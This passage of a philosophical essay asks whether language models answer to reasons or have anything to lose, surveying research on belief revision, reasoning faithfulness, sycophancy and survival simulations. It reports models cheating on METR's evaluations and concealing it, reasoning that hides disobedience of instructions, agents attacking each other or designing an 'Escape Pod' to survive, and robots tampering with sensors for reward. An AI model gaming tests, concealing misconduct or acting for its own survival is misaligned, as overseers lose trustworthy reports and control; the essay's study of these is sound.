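Researchers can test how a model responds to a conflict between its draft and a laboratory result, whether or not the model minds the conflict. One good response is weak evidence that the model answers to the result, since a model that reacted only to the letter H would also withdraw the drug. Even a whole conversation of consistent replies may be weak evidence. *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models* (Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues, 2026) concludes that consistent beliefs and consistent-looking replies do not necessarily occur together.

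### What would count as evidence

A correction is better evidence if it has some of these features:

- The model makes it before anyone objects, so it is not simply giving way to a user.
- The model also makes it in cases unlike its training examples, such as a new drug or a result in a nurse's handwritten note.
- The model makes it even if leaving the mistake in would score better by the standard used in training. For example, the patient may have said that she likes the drug and will be rating the answer.
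- The correction depends on the reason that the model gives. If someone changes the potassium value to a normal one but leaves the H on the page, the model keeps the drug.

*Position* (2026), a paper on training models to be self-consistent, uses the last of these to define faithfulness. Written reasoning is faithful if the model behaves as the reasoning implies when someone changes the factors presented there as decisive. Most experiments test only one or two of the four features.

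### Changing one belief and keeping the rest

When the laboratory calls about the burst blood cells, the model should stop believing that the patient's potassium is high, but it should not forget that she is allergic to penicillin. The best-known theory of belief revision, AGM, is named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. Its central principle, according to the survey *From Doyle to AGM* (2026), is to change as little as possible to accommodate new information.

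*AGM-Bench*, presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026, tested seven leading models against the theory's rules in 2,400 artificial scenarios. The models accepted new information at high rates and seldom contradicted themselves. But they systematically changed more than the information required and gave up unrelated beliefs. After several revisions in a row, they also held on to information the scenario had withdrawn. Two models trained to reason at length, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, handled a single revision better than ordinary chat models but got worse faster as the revisions continued.

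The high rate of acceptance deserves little weight, because a model that believed everything it was told would also pass. It would accept both the laboratory's message and the patient's mistaken assurance that her potassium is fine. AGM assumes that a thinker should believe any new information, which its critics dispute. The lost beliefs are more informative. Nothing in the laboratory's message bears on penicillin, so a model that drops its belief in the allergy is not responding to what the message supports.

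*When Should Models Change Their Minds?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three errors. A model may change its mind when the evidence has not changed, fail to change it when the evidence has, or let irrelevant remarks sway it. In one of the paper's tasks, the model keeps a list of the rules that could explain how an experimenter labels groups of three numbers. Suppose the candidate rules are that the numbers ascend, that they add up to more than 10, and that the largest and smallest differ by at most 5. The experimenter says that 3, 8, 1 fits the hidden rule. These numbers do not ascend, and the largest and smallest differ by 7, so only the sum rule survives. If the experimenter then admits to a mistake and says that 3, 8, 1 does not fit, the model has to drop the sum rule and restore the other two. The laboratory's message calls for a similar revision, because the model has to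 drop whatever it inferred from the false reading.

In a pilot study with irrelevant remarks mixed in, three leading models got between 20 and 47 per cent of 135 such problems wrong. A much smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, failed to update properly on 60 per cent of the problems that contained a correction, though the scoring was strict and one error in three attempts counted as a failure. Xu and colleagues then gave it reinforcement learning, with a reward for how closely its list matched the right one:

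| Qwen3.5-9B's failures | Before training | After training on number rules |
|---|---|---|
| Not updating, number rules | 60% | 8% |
| Swayed by irrelevant remarks, number rules | 84% | 19% |
| Not updating, faults in electrical circuits | 63% | 21% |

The training included no circuits and no irrelevant remarks, so the model improved in cases unlike those it had trained on. Optimisation removed most of the failures in this experiment, although Sarma reads failures of this general kind as inevitable in any optimised system. However, the reward came from a program that could work out the right answer. Human raters, who sometimes prefer a pleasing answer, might not produce the same improvement.

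A model can reason well from fixed premises and still revise its conclusions poorly when the premises change. In *DeltaLogic*, the small model Qwen3-1.7B got 67 per cent of its first answers right, but only 47 per cent after a slight change to the premises. That result comes from only 30 problems.

### Changing a belief by the right amount

Evidence often makes a claim more likely without settling it. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, measured whether models shift their probabilities as far as they should. For two rival claims $c_1$ and $c_2$ and some evidence $x$, Bayes' theorem requires that

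$$\log\frac{P(c_1\mid x)}{P(c_2\mid x)}-\log\frac{P(c_1)}{P(c_2)}=\log\frac{P(x\mid c_1)}{P(x\mid c_2)}$$

The left side is how far the odds between the claims move, and the right side is how much better the first claim predicts the evidence than the second. In one of their items, a speaker's favourite author is Jane Austen or William Shakespeare, and the evidence is that the speaker prefers "social observers". Suppose a model starts with odds of 1 to 2 for Austen over Shakespeare, and treats the remark as four times as likely from someone who loves Austen as from someone who loves Shakespeare. The odds should move to 2 to 1. If they only reach 1 to 1, the model has moved half as far as it should on the logarithmic scale.

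Imran and colleagues calculated both sides for 6,460 cases. Their Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between the two sides. They also report the slope, which is roughly how far a model moves for each unit it should move. A perfect reasoner would score 1 on both measures.

| Model family | Parameters (billions) | Coefficient | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.14 | 0.477 | 0.351 |
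| GPT-2 | 1.61 | 0.595 | 0.329 |
| Llama 3 | 1.24 | 0.658 | 0.381 |
| Llama 3 | 8.03 | 0.739 | 0.457 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3.09 | 0.667 | 0.390 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14.77 | 0.743 | 0.482 |

Larger models were more coherent. Across all the models tested, the coefficient correlated at 0.906 with the logarithm of parameter count. But every model moved too little, which the coefficient does not measure. A model that always moved exactly half as far as it should would still score 1.

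The measure also takes both sides of the equation from the model's own probabilities. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) points out that this makes it a test of self-consistency. A model with absurd but consistent ideas about novelists could therefore get a perfect score.

On a poster about the study, Imran and colleagues say the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that language models are "stochastic parrots", which string together likely words without understanding them. The results suggest that larger models keep better track of how one statement bears on another. But these models had only learned to predict text, and this kind of coherence helps with prediction, since people who like social observers may well name Austen more often. If Hofweber and colleagues are right that norms of coherence apply only to systems with beliefs, a rising coefficient does not show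 that those norms apply to these models.

In *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) compare the probabilities that language models state with the decisions they make. They give leading models problems in medical diagnosis, and derive conditions under which a model's stated probabilities cannot be the true beliefs of any rational agent. Suppose, for example, that a model gives one patient a 20 per cent chance of having a disease and an otherwise identical patient a 40 per cent chance, but treats only the first. No fixed weighing of harms and benefits would justify both decisions.

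### Reasoning about what one must do

*Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can draw conclusions about obligation and permission. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, scored 84 per cent on simple inferences, or 97 per cent when the prompt included worked examples. Most of the models tended to accept that whatever is not permitted is not obligatory, but often rejected the logically equivalent inference that whatever is obligatory is permitted.

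Some of these errors are disputable. Given the premise that people must look after their health, GPT-4o did not conclude that they "can choose to" do so. The benchmark counts this as a mistake, but many people would agree with the model, since "can choose to" suggests that they may also choose not to.

The influence of content is more troubling. Without worked examples, GPT-4o scored 94 per cent when the statements fitted common sense and 72 per cent when they conflicted with it. An inference's validity does not depend on whether its conclusion sounds true, so the model was partly responding to something irrelevant.

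This benchmark tests whether a model understands norms. A model would need to understand a norm to recognise it as binding on itself, but it could understand the norm without recognising it as binding, just as a historian can work out exactly what Roman law required of a soldier without being bound by it. Even a perfect score would therefore leave open the main question of whether the model recognises any norm as binding on itself.

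### Whether the stated reasons do the work

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. To find out whether this reasoning shows what influenced the answer, researchers add a hint that points to a wrong answer, select the cases where the model switches to that answer, and check whether its reasoning mentions using the hint. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) reports a 2025 experiment in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it about 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 per cent.

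*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports a similar test of 12 openly available models on 498 multiple-choice questions. By Young's main measure, the models disclosed the hint in 70 per cent of the cases where it had changed their answer. The rate ranged from 40 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 90 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 75 per cent, up from the earlier 39 per cent, but the rise may not reflect a change in the model, because Young used more explicit hints and a broader criterion for disclosure.

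The rates also depended on how Young measured disclosure. His main measure used another model, Claude Sonnet 4, to classify whether the reasoning had *relied* on the hint. His second used a program to search for telltale words such as "professor", then used three other models to classify only the cases where the program found none.

| Hint | Disclosed, main measure | Disclosed, second measure |
|---|---|---|
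| "You gave this answer before" | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| "A Stanford professor believes this" | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's data | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| "The automatic grader expects this" | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer from unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

When the professor's opinion changed the models' answer, they nearly always mentioned him, but in almost half of these cases the judge did not find that their reasoning depended on him. Similarly, a doctor persuaded by a professor's view could write "Professor Lee favours this drug" in her notes and then give three other reasons for choosing it.

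Users often see only the final answer, which discloses much less than the reasoning. By a rough keyword count, the models acknowledged the hint in their reasoning about 87.5 per cent of the time, but in their answers only 28.6 per cent of the time. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), which uses the same data, found that in 55.4 per cent of 10,506 cases the reasoning acknowledged the hint but the answer did not. A patient might therefore read an explanation about potassium and the heart when the model had relied on a consultant's name.

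Written reasoning can also hide a model's decision to do a different task from the one it was given. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026), models were instructed to stay faithful to a source document. On sources that the study classes as opposing, 65 per cent of Claude's reasoning argued that the source was misinformation and then departed from it. This reasoning may well contain the model's real reason for departing from the source, and it may even be a good reason. But the reasoning looks so responsible that a reader who had not seen the original instruction would not know the model had disobeyed it.

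Planted hints are artificial, so Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked for mistakes that models make on ordinary requests. In one request, a user asked Google's Gemma-3-27B to explain code containing a function called randomNum(max, min). The function picks a whole number from 0 to one less than its first input and adds the second, so randomNum(10, 2) gives a number from 2 to 11. Gemma said 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 attempts. When Karvonen and colleagues renamed the inputs "a" and "b", without changing what the code did, Gemma made the mistake only once in 30 attempts. It had been relying on the names.

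This is the right kind of test because it changes one possible reason and leaves the others alone. It is also hard to replace with tools that describe a network's internal activity. Karvonen and colleagues tried three such tools, and none helped another AI system predict which changes to the text would alter a model's behaviour.

However, *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that written reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to get the answer, and that models sometimes keep writing long after they have settled on one. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) tests whether a model relies on its reasoning by inserting errors into it and checking whether they carry through to the rest of the text. A conflict between a common drug and a potassium result may be easy for the medical model to detect, so it could reach its decision before writing any explanation.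 The explanation might still give the right reason, but to find out, someone would have to change the potassium value and see whether the decision changes.

### Approval and scores

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with people or please them. In Young's experiment, the models switched to the professor's wrong answer in 2,034 of 5,976 runs, or 34 per cent. Not all of this is flattery, because an expert's opinion is evidence and the models had no information that Young had made it wrong on purpose. But if uncertainty alone explained the switching, the less accurate models should have switched more often. Across all the types of hint, Qwen3.5-27B switched most often, in 45 per cent of runs, although it answered 85 per cent of the questions correctly without a hint. Seed-1.6-Flash answered only 72 per cent correctly without a hint and switched in 22 per cent of runs.

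A model can also pursue a score directly. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. But the model cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same basic set-up. In one task, it got hold of hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In others, it submitted work containing code that would reveal the tests METR was going to run.

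GPT-5.6's time horizon is 11.3 hours if METR counts cheating as failure, as it normally does. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts this about level with Claude Opus 4.6. If METR counts cheating as success, the figure is over 270 hours. Leaving out attempts that involved cheating gives 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR does not consider any of these figures robust, and adds that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

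Suppose a model is asked to write a program that schedules hospital appointments without clashes, and hidden tests measure its success. A program usually passes because it avoids clashes, so passing is good evidence that it works. But if the model finds the expected outputs and writes a program that only prints them, the program will pass even though it cannot schedule anything. The model has still failed, because the task was to schedule appointments without clashes and the tests were only a way of checking that.

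Cheating shows that the score influenced the model's behaviour more than the task did, but the model may still have been able to tell the two apart. METR says that GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes concealed misbehaviour, and that in one incident reported by OpenAI the model told another copy of itself to hide evidence. A system that hides something may well represent it as something people would object to. If so, it knows the standard but lacks a tendency to follow it when a higher score is available.

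### Failures that people share

People have all these failings. In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, volunteers judged the lengths of lines after hearing several others give a plainly wrong answer, and they repeated that answer about a third of the time. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who strongly favoured the rightmost of four identical pairs of stockings, though none of them mentioned its position as a reason. In 2011, investigators reported that teachers in Atlanta had corrected their pupils' test papers to raise their schools' scores. The teachers did this even though they knew what education was for. If such failures showed that someone could not answer to reasons, then most people could not answer to reasons.

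Comparisons under similar conditions are rarer. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models*, gave models questionnaires, puzzles and games that psychologists and economists use with people. Larger models were more rational overall, and the models responded like people in some areas and very differently in others.

*Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty* tested how well Llama-3.1-70B estimated an opponent's cards at poker. The model gave weak hands a 17 per cent probability when the right figure was 66, which resembles people's known tendency to neglect how common things are. It also changed its estimates by nearly the same amount whether the new evidence was strong or weak. This second failure is worse, whoever makes it, because it means reacting to the arrival of evidence but not to its strength.

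### What the results mean for the six views

Enactivists never based their case on how well models perform. Training cut Qwen's failures from 60 per cent to 8 but did not give the model a body to maintain, so the improvement does not count against them, and a failure would not have supported them. Realists did not predict any particular score either, since they think the evidence about the hidden rule supports the same conclusion whether or not any model draws it. They treat the results only as evidence of which reasons a model can recognise. By Dennett's test, for example, the code was not Gemma's reason for saying 2 to 9, because the names of the inputs predicted its answer much better than the code did.

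People who think that norms need a subject who cares have more to explain. Haugeland's chemist refuses to tolerate a conflict between her beliefs, whereas the models in *AGM-Bench* often kept information that the scenario had withdrawn. These failures look like a lack of care, but Xu and colleagues eliminated most of them by rewarding accurate lists. If a lack of care had caused the failures, training that added no care should not have fixed them. A defender could reply that the training instilled a slight form of care, which would concede that optimisation can produce it. They could also say that the trained model still has no real understanding, a claim that no test score could refute.

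The views based on self-government and on mutual accountability set standards for systems, so poor results count against the models, not the views. A model that abandons a correct answer when it reads a professor's name has a weak commitment by Fleig-Goldstein's measure. A model that loses track of a penicillin allergy when the potassium result changes is a poor scorekeeper in Brandom's sense. If a model's answer leaves out the ground the model relied on, nobody who reads only the answer can challenge that ground.

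The view that selection and training are enough comes closest to predicting the whole pattern. On this view, a model will exploit a score wherever it can score well without doing the task, and will follow the evidence wherever training rewarded that. But the view could have explained the opposite results almost as easily. If GPT-5.6 Sol had never cheated, a defender could have said that its training had selected for solving tasks. The view yields a firm prediction only when people know what the training rewarded, and companies seldom publish this in detail. Xu and colleagues did, so their experiment is a fairer test. They rewarded correct lists of number rules, and the model also got better at diagnosing circuits and ignoring distractions. This suggests that training had strengthened a general way of handling evidence, not only the answers that earned the reward.

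## Whether a machine can be given something to lose

If enactivists are right that trained systems lack a stake of their own, engineers might try to supply one by building a machine with needs it can fail to meet. Researchers have explored this idea with models of animals, small neural networks, and programs that must earn the cost of running a language model.

### Reward that depends on need

DQN earned the same reward for a point however many points it already had. Food is different, because a hungry animal values it and a full one may not. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, built this difference into the definition of reward. Homeostasis is the regulation of internal conditions, such as temperature and blood sugar, within limits compatible with life. In their theory, each condition has a set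 point, which is its ideal level. An animal's drive $D$ is its distance from its set points, and its reward $r$ is the reduction in that distance:

$$D(H)=\Big(\sum_i |h_i^*-h_i|^{\,n}\Big)^{1/m},\qquad r=D(H)-D(H+K)$$

Here $H$ is the animal's present state, $h_i$ is the level of condition $i$, and $h_i^*$ is its set point. $K$ is the change an outcome causes, and $n$ and $m$ determine how quickly drive grows with distance.

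Suppose energy is the only condition an animal regulates, its set point is 100, and both exponents are 1. A piece of food adds 20. If the animal's energy is 70, eating reduces its distance from the set point from 30 to 10, for a reward of 20. If its energy is 95, eating raises it to 115. The distance grows from 5 to 15, so the same food brings a penalty of 10.

With these exponents, the food is worth 20 whether the level is 60 or 70, though one would expect a hungrier animal to value it more. Keramati and Gutkin therefore make $n$ greater than $m$, and both greater than 1. If $n$ is 4 and $m$ is 2, drive is the square of the distance. The food is then worth 30² − 10² = 800 at a level of 70, and 40² − 20² = 1,200 at a level of 60.

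They also prove that an animal that maximises this reward keeps its condition as close as possible to the set points over time, provided that it gives later rewards less weight. If time passes in steps and each step reduces the weight by a factor $\gamma$ below 1, the total reward is

$$\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t(D_t-D_{t+1}) = D_0-(1-\gamma)\sum_{t\ge 1}\gamma^{t-1}D_t$$

The animal cannot change its starting point $D_0$, so it can increase the total only by reducing later deviations. Without discounting, gains and losses along the way would cancel, so an animal that nearly starved and then recovered would end with the same total as one that had stayed healthy.

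The theory also explains why animals act before a need arises. In one experiment, researchers gave animals a cue and then injected them with alcohol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days the drop in temperature gradually disappeared, as the animals learned to warm up at the cue. On the ninth day the researchers gave the cue without the injection, and the animals' temperature rose above normal.

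The formula makes the value of food depend on the animal's condition, but heat has "value" for a thermostat in the same way, and only until the room reaches 20 degrees. The formula describes how a need can guide behaviour. In a living animal, a large distance from the set point also means that tissues are failing, but in a computer simulation it may be only a large number.

### A network that regulates its own learning

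Many definitions of intelligence refer to achieving goals. Man and Damasio (2019), in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, ask whose goals these are. They propose using advances in soft materials to build robots that regulate their own bodily condition and aim to preserve themselves. Such robots might have an equivalent of feelings, and under certain conditions might care about what they do or think.

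With the Google researcher Hartmut Neven, they later tried a version of the idea in software. Man, Damasio and Neven (2022), in *Need is All You Need*, trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits that could also change its learning rate, the size of the steps by which training adjusts it. Digits from 5 to 9 raised the rate and digits from 0 to 4 lowered it. Every so often, for instance after every 100 images, the network could "ingest" a digit or reject it:

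1. It classified the digit, say as an 8, which would raise its learning rate by a fixed step.
2. It simulated training itself on recent images at the higher rate, and again at its present rate.
3. If the higher rate gave better accuracy, it ingested the digit and kept that rate. Otherwise it rejected the digit.

Man and colleagues then kept changing the task by swapping labels. After one swap, for example, every image of a zero was labelled "nine" and every image of a nine "zero". When labels never changed, an ordinary network with a constant learning rate was the most accurate. The self-regulating network was only slightly less accurate with up to about ten swaps per pass through the data. At 500 swaps per pass, or one every 100 images, the ordinary network's accuracy fell almost to the level of guessing, while the self-regulating network kept improving. A third network, whose learning rate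 drifted at random, gave wildly varying results.

The experiment shows that adjusting the learning rate helps when a task keeps changing, but it is weaker evidence that vulnerability helps. Man and colleagues did not compare their network with the standard methods for adjusting step sizes, and they used only two simple image datasets.

They also say that a network that misidentifies a digit can mispredict the digit's effect on it. In their published pseudocode, however, the effect depends on the label the network predicts, not the true one. If the network mistakes a 3 for an 8, the 3 has the effect of an 8, so the network cannot be wrong about the effect. Its mistakes still matter in the second step, where it checks its accuracy against the labels it was given.

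Later designs tie a system's condition more closely to its abilities. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) defines vulnerability as a circle in which an agent's needs affect its ability to meet them, so that "it gets harder to take care of oneself as one falls apart". *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) describes ways to simulate this, such as making an agent's sensors less precise as damage accumulates or energy runs down. A robot low on charge would then see less clearly and have more trouble finding the charger. The paper argues that such agents would learn to keep their future options open. If several agents lived together, each would also have to model how the others affect those options, and the paper presents this as a route to care.

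### A cost or a need

Sceptics can reply that all of these designs only add one more term to an objective. *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) does this openly, by subtracting a cost for internal imbalance from the reward for the task:

$$r = r_{\text{task}}-\lambda\,c_H$$

It suggests that task success may then be unable to make up for a breakdown inside the agent. Subtraction alone does not guarantee this, because if $\lambda$ is 2, an action that earns 50 and adds 20 to the cost still comes out 10 ahead. The formula would also work the same way if $c_H$ measured the untidiness of a hospital ward, which has nothing to do with the agent's own condition.

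The other side holds that an organism's needs are physical facts with consequences, whatever the organism is trying to do. Man and colleagues make a similar complaint about earlier systems, whose designers had them keep an arbitrary value within a range and called this homeostasis. Suppose engineers change a robot's set point for battery charge from 100 to 0. The robot will work just as hard to empty its battery as it did to charge it, and when it succeeds it will stop running. It still needs charge to run, just as a patient who loses her appetite still needs food. An objective can include a term that tracks a need of this kind, but the need itself is not part of the objective.

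Zare develops this thought in her account of "endogenous stakes", which requires an internal variable that matters to the system's continued integrity or its capacity to act. The system must monitor that variable over time, and the variable must change what the system attends to and does. She contrasts a flat battery with a sentence that describes one. A language model can ignore the sentence or contradict it a moment later, and a new instruction can override it, but nothing a robot says will let it run on a flat battery. Her account allows any medium, so a loop made of text would qualify if it could constrain a system as inescapably as a battery does.

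Zare has identified a real difference, but an inescapable constraint is not enough to give a system something to lose. A phone monitors its battery, dims its screen when the charge is low, and cannot run on an empty one, yet few people think the phone has anything at stake. She could answer that the phone's regulation is too simple, since she also requires the system to predict its needs and reorganise its activity around them. But it is not obvious why more elaborate regulation would make stopping a loss for the system.

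A flat battery also leaves the phone intact. Someone can charge the phone a year later and it will carry on, whereas a starved cell has fallen apart. A robot that corroded unless it kept oiling itself would be closer to the cell. Even then, what the robot needs to continue may not be good for it. A hurricane needs warm water to continue, but warm water doesn't seem to be good for the hurricane.

### Agents that must find resources

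Language models complicate the matter because they can talk and act as if survival mattered to them. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed agents controlled by such models in a simulated 30-by-30 grid. Moving used 2 units of energy, staying put used 1, and a source of food supplied 50. An agent that ran out of energy died. The prompt included these rules but no instruction to survive.

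In one test, two agents had 20 units of energy each and no food, but either could kill the other and take its energy. One agent said, "Apologies, but I need energy to survive. Initiating attack." Masumori and Ikegami then added the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game" to the prompt and repeated the test.

| Model | Trials with an attack | After adding the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 16.7% |
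| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 50% | 50% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 50% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% |

Every figure is a multiple of one sixth, which suggests that each condition had only six trials. GPT-4o therefore probably went from five attacks to one.

GPT-4o's aggression mostly disappeared when it was told it was playing a game, but this doesn't establish whether the model had a need of its own. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that the aggression may reflect a genuine survival instinct, since it depended on whether the model was told it was in a game. One could equally conclude that the model had no such need, because a starving woman stays hungry when someone tells her she is in a game. The prompt was the model's only evidence of whether the energy mattered, and the added sentence was true. When an agent "died", the program stopped requesting that agent's moves, and GPT-4o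 itself was unaffected.

In another test, the agents had to collect treasure. GPT-4o always complied when the route was safe, but in only a third of trials when the route crossed poison. This could be self-preservation, but GPT-4o could also have avoided the poison for the sake of the task, since a dead agent cannot collect treasure. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini-2.5-Pro always complied, but they advanced only about 7 steps on average on the poisoned route, compared with 13 or 14 on the safe one, which suggests that the poison stopped them.

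Behaviour that avoids shutdown therefore need not come from an interest in continuing. A model may be imitating people who want to live, and Masumori and Ikegami themselves attribute the behaviour to survival reasoning in human text. The model may also need to keep running to finish a task, or training may have rewarded it for staying on. Conversely, a patient under anaesthetic has an interest in staying alive even though she does nothing to protect herself.

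A newer simulation makes thinking itself costly. In *The Energy Society*, Hansen, Tonini and colleagues (2026) charged five agents for every token they generated:

$$C = 0.015\,T\sqrt{S}$$

$T$ is the number of tokens and $S$ is the model's size in billions of parameters. A model of size 9 that writes 10,000 tokens uses 0.015 × 10,000 × 3 = 450 units of energy. Correct answers to exam questions earned 200, 500 or 800 units, depending on difficulty. An agent with no energy stopped until another agent donated some.

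The prompt told every agent that its main motivation was survival. In some runs it also told each agent to maximise its own energy, and in others to maximise the group's total energy. With the selfish goal, no agent donated energy, and the three smallest models stayed active for all 30 rounds. With the shared goal, 29 per cent of the actions taken by one of the three, Gemma4-E4B, were donations, and it ran out of energy itself in two of the five runs. Most donations went to the two largest models, which used energy fastest.

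People also sacrifice themselves for others, so the donations do not prove that Gemma4-E4B had nothing at stake. But the goal in the prompt largely determined how much weight it gave its own survival. Hansen and colleagues say they use "survival" only as an analogy.

*OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) gave six agents internet access, long-term memory and a budget of real money for their calls to language models, and treated running out as death. None of the agents earned enough to last. After about six weeks the researchers began paying a basic income of $15 a day. The first money any agent earned was $5, from a stranger who bought a book of essays by an agent called sami.

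An empty budget is more like a flat battery than a description of one, because every word the agent generates uses some of the budget, and it cannot generate any more once the budget is gone. The researchers could and did suspend the penalty, but this does not show that the stakes were unreal, since an infant also depends on others to keep it alive. A more serious problem is that the researchers had removed an instruction not to pursue self-preservation and told the agents that they were "artificial life". The agents then acted on their own initiative much more, and Masumori and colleagues admit that they cannot separate the effect of this wording from anything that emerged by itself.

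### Whose loss it would be

It is unclear what would suffer the loss if sami ran out of money. One candidate is the network's parameters, or weights. But sami and another agent, uro, both used Claude Sonnet 4.6, so if sami stopped, the weights would be unchanged and uro would keep using them. Weights are lost only when someone deletes every copy, and nothing sami earned or spent could cause that.

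Another candidate for the subject is the running copy, the process that is generating words at a given time. It can end, but it does so whenever sami goes to sleep, and no amount of money can prevent this. Each time sami woke, a session with no memory of its own read the files left by earlier sessions. Sami compared this to reading a predecessor's diary, and rewrote its description of itself to greet "the next self who wakes up".

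The character sami is a better candidate. It has a name, a store of memories and a description of itself, all of which shape what it does next. Over the weeks, it also became easier to tell the six agents apart by the writing they produced on their own, though the measure tracked their concerns and behaviour, not a stable personality. A character like this could lose its memories or its projects. It is also easy to move to a different model, because the files that describe sami do not depend on a particular one.

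The character that an ordinary chatbot presents is less stable. Zare cites experiments in which models' expressed values became less consistent as conversations grew longer, and others in which researchers changed a model's traits by altering its internal activity. She concludes that people can adjust such a character, and that it is not a commitment that maintains itself. The medical model has even less to lose than sami. If the hospital's server failed during a consultation, another server could load the same weights and the text so far, and continue in the same manner.

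Backups shrink the possible loss further. The OpenLife agents designed an "Escape Pod" for themselves. If the machine hosting one agent fails and the others agree that the agent is gone, an encrypted copy may move to a new machine. The failure would be only an interruption if the copy were perfect, but an agent restored from a week-old copy would lose that week. *Synthetic Linguistic Agency* (2026) describes another system, aRtificiaL Death, whose agents die irreversibly but leave records of their experience to a new agent.

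A system with a backup might still have something to lose. If a machine could make an exact duplicate of the physician, she might still object to being killed. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that being replaced by a replica is about as good as ordinary survival, but many people reject this. An enactivist can add that a cell would still have to work to hold itself together even if a laboratory could build another like it. On this view, whether a system has something to lose depends on how it maintains itself, and a copy elsewhere makes no difference.

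Backups raise a difficulty for the view that loss must be final. Suppose two hospitals use identical medical models. If the first hospital's server fails, its model's weights will be lost, but an engineer at the second hospital has secretly kept a copy of its model. Both models detect the potassium result and withdraw the drug. It would be very strange if a copy that neither model has any information about meant that only the first answered to the result.

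### Survival and truth

Even if engineers built a machine with something to lose, it might care only about surviving. Some accuracy would help it survive. A robot that is wrong about where its charger is will run out of power, and Keramati and Gutkin suggest that animals overeat partly because they misjudge from taste how well food will meet their needs. Both mistakes are about things that affect the system itself.

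A need can also give a system a reason to deceive itself. Suppose a robot has a charge of 70 and a set point of 100, and the simple version of Keramati and Gutkin's formula calculates its reward from its sensor reading. Plugging in for a while would add 20 to its charge, for a reward of 20. If the robot could instead alter its sensor to read 100, its measured distance from the set point would fall from 30 to 0, for a reward of 30. Recharging would then bring no further reward, so the robot would eventually run out of power even though its need for charge was real.

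In *Who cares about a computation?* (2026), the mathematician David Spivak imagines an AI that looks after its own servers and would lose its weights for ever if they failed. He says that for the AI to care about the servers, something would have to make it *want* them to be healthy, so that the easiest way to stop being bothered by a fault was to fix it rather than silence the alarm. He thinks evolution did this for organisms, because those whose signals were wrong or easy to override died out, but he does not know how to do it for machines.

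The patient's potassium is a different problem, because it doesn't affect the machine's own condition unless someone connects the two. Suppose the medical model spends 6 credits on each answer and receives 10 when the patient is satisfied. Accurate but unwelcome advice satisfies half of the patients, so the model loses an average of 1 credit per answer. A soothing falsehood satisfies nine in ten, so the model gains an average of 3. A model that depended on these credits would have a stronger reason to lie than one with nothing to lose.

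The hospital could pay for accuracy instead, perhaps by waiting for a second blood test before paying. But then the incentive to be accurate would come from the test, and a reward in training could provide the same incentive without threatening the model's existence. Xu and colleagues, for example, taught Qwen to follow evidence without making it fear for anything.

The simulations show signs of the same risk. In *The Energy Society*, agents with the selfish goal more often advised several others to attempt the same job while planning a different one for themselves. This was often bad advice, because agents that share a job split the reward. Hansen and colleagues also cite an experiment in which competitive survival pressure made agents perform worse in debates, apparently because they prioritised winning over being right.

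Man and colleagues recognise that self-preserving robots could be dangerous, and suggest giving them further feelings so that they can understand others' self-interest. Empathy might stop the medical model from lying to a patient for money, but not necessarily from lying to spare her distress.

Spivak writes that to care about something is to see a possibility for it and to stay answerable to its actual condition, even when a measurement no longer tracks that condition. His definition does not mention survival. He imagines a computer in charge of a patient, told to make sure it can detect a heartbeat. It could succeed by playing a recording of a heartbeat while the patient died. Someone who cared for her would check on her. Concern for the patient is much closer to a concern for truth than the robot's need for charge is, and it can conflict with self-preservation. A physician who discovers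 that her mistake killed a patient may lose her licence if she reports it, so having something to lose gives her a reason to stay silent.
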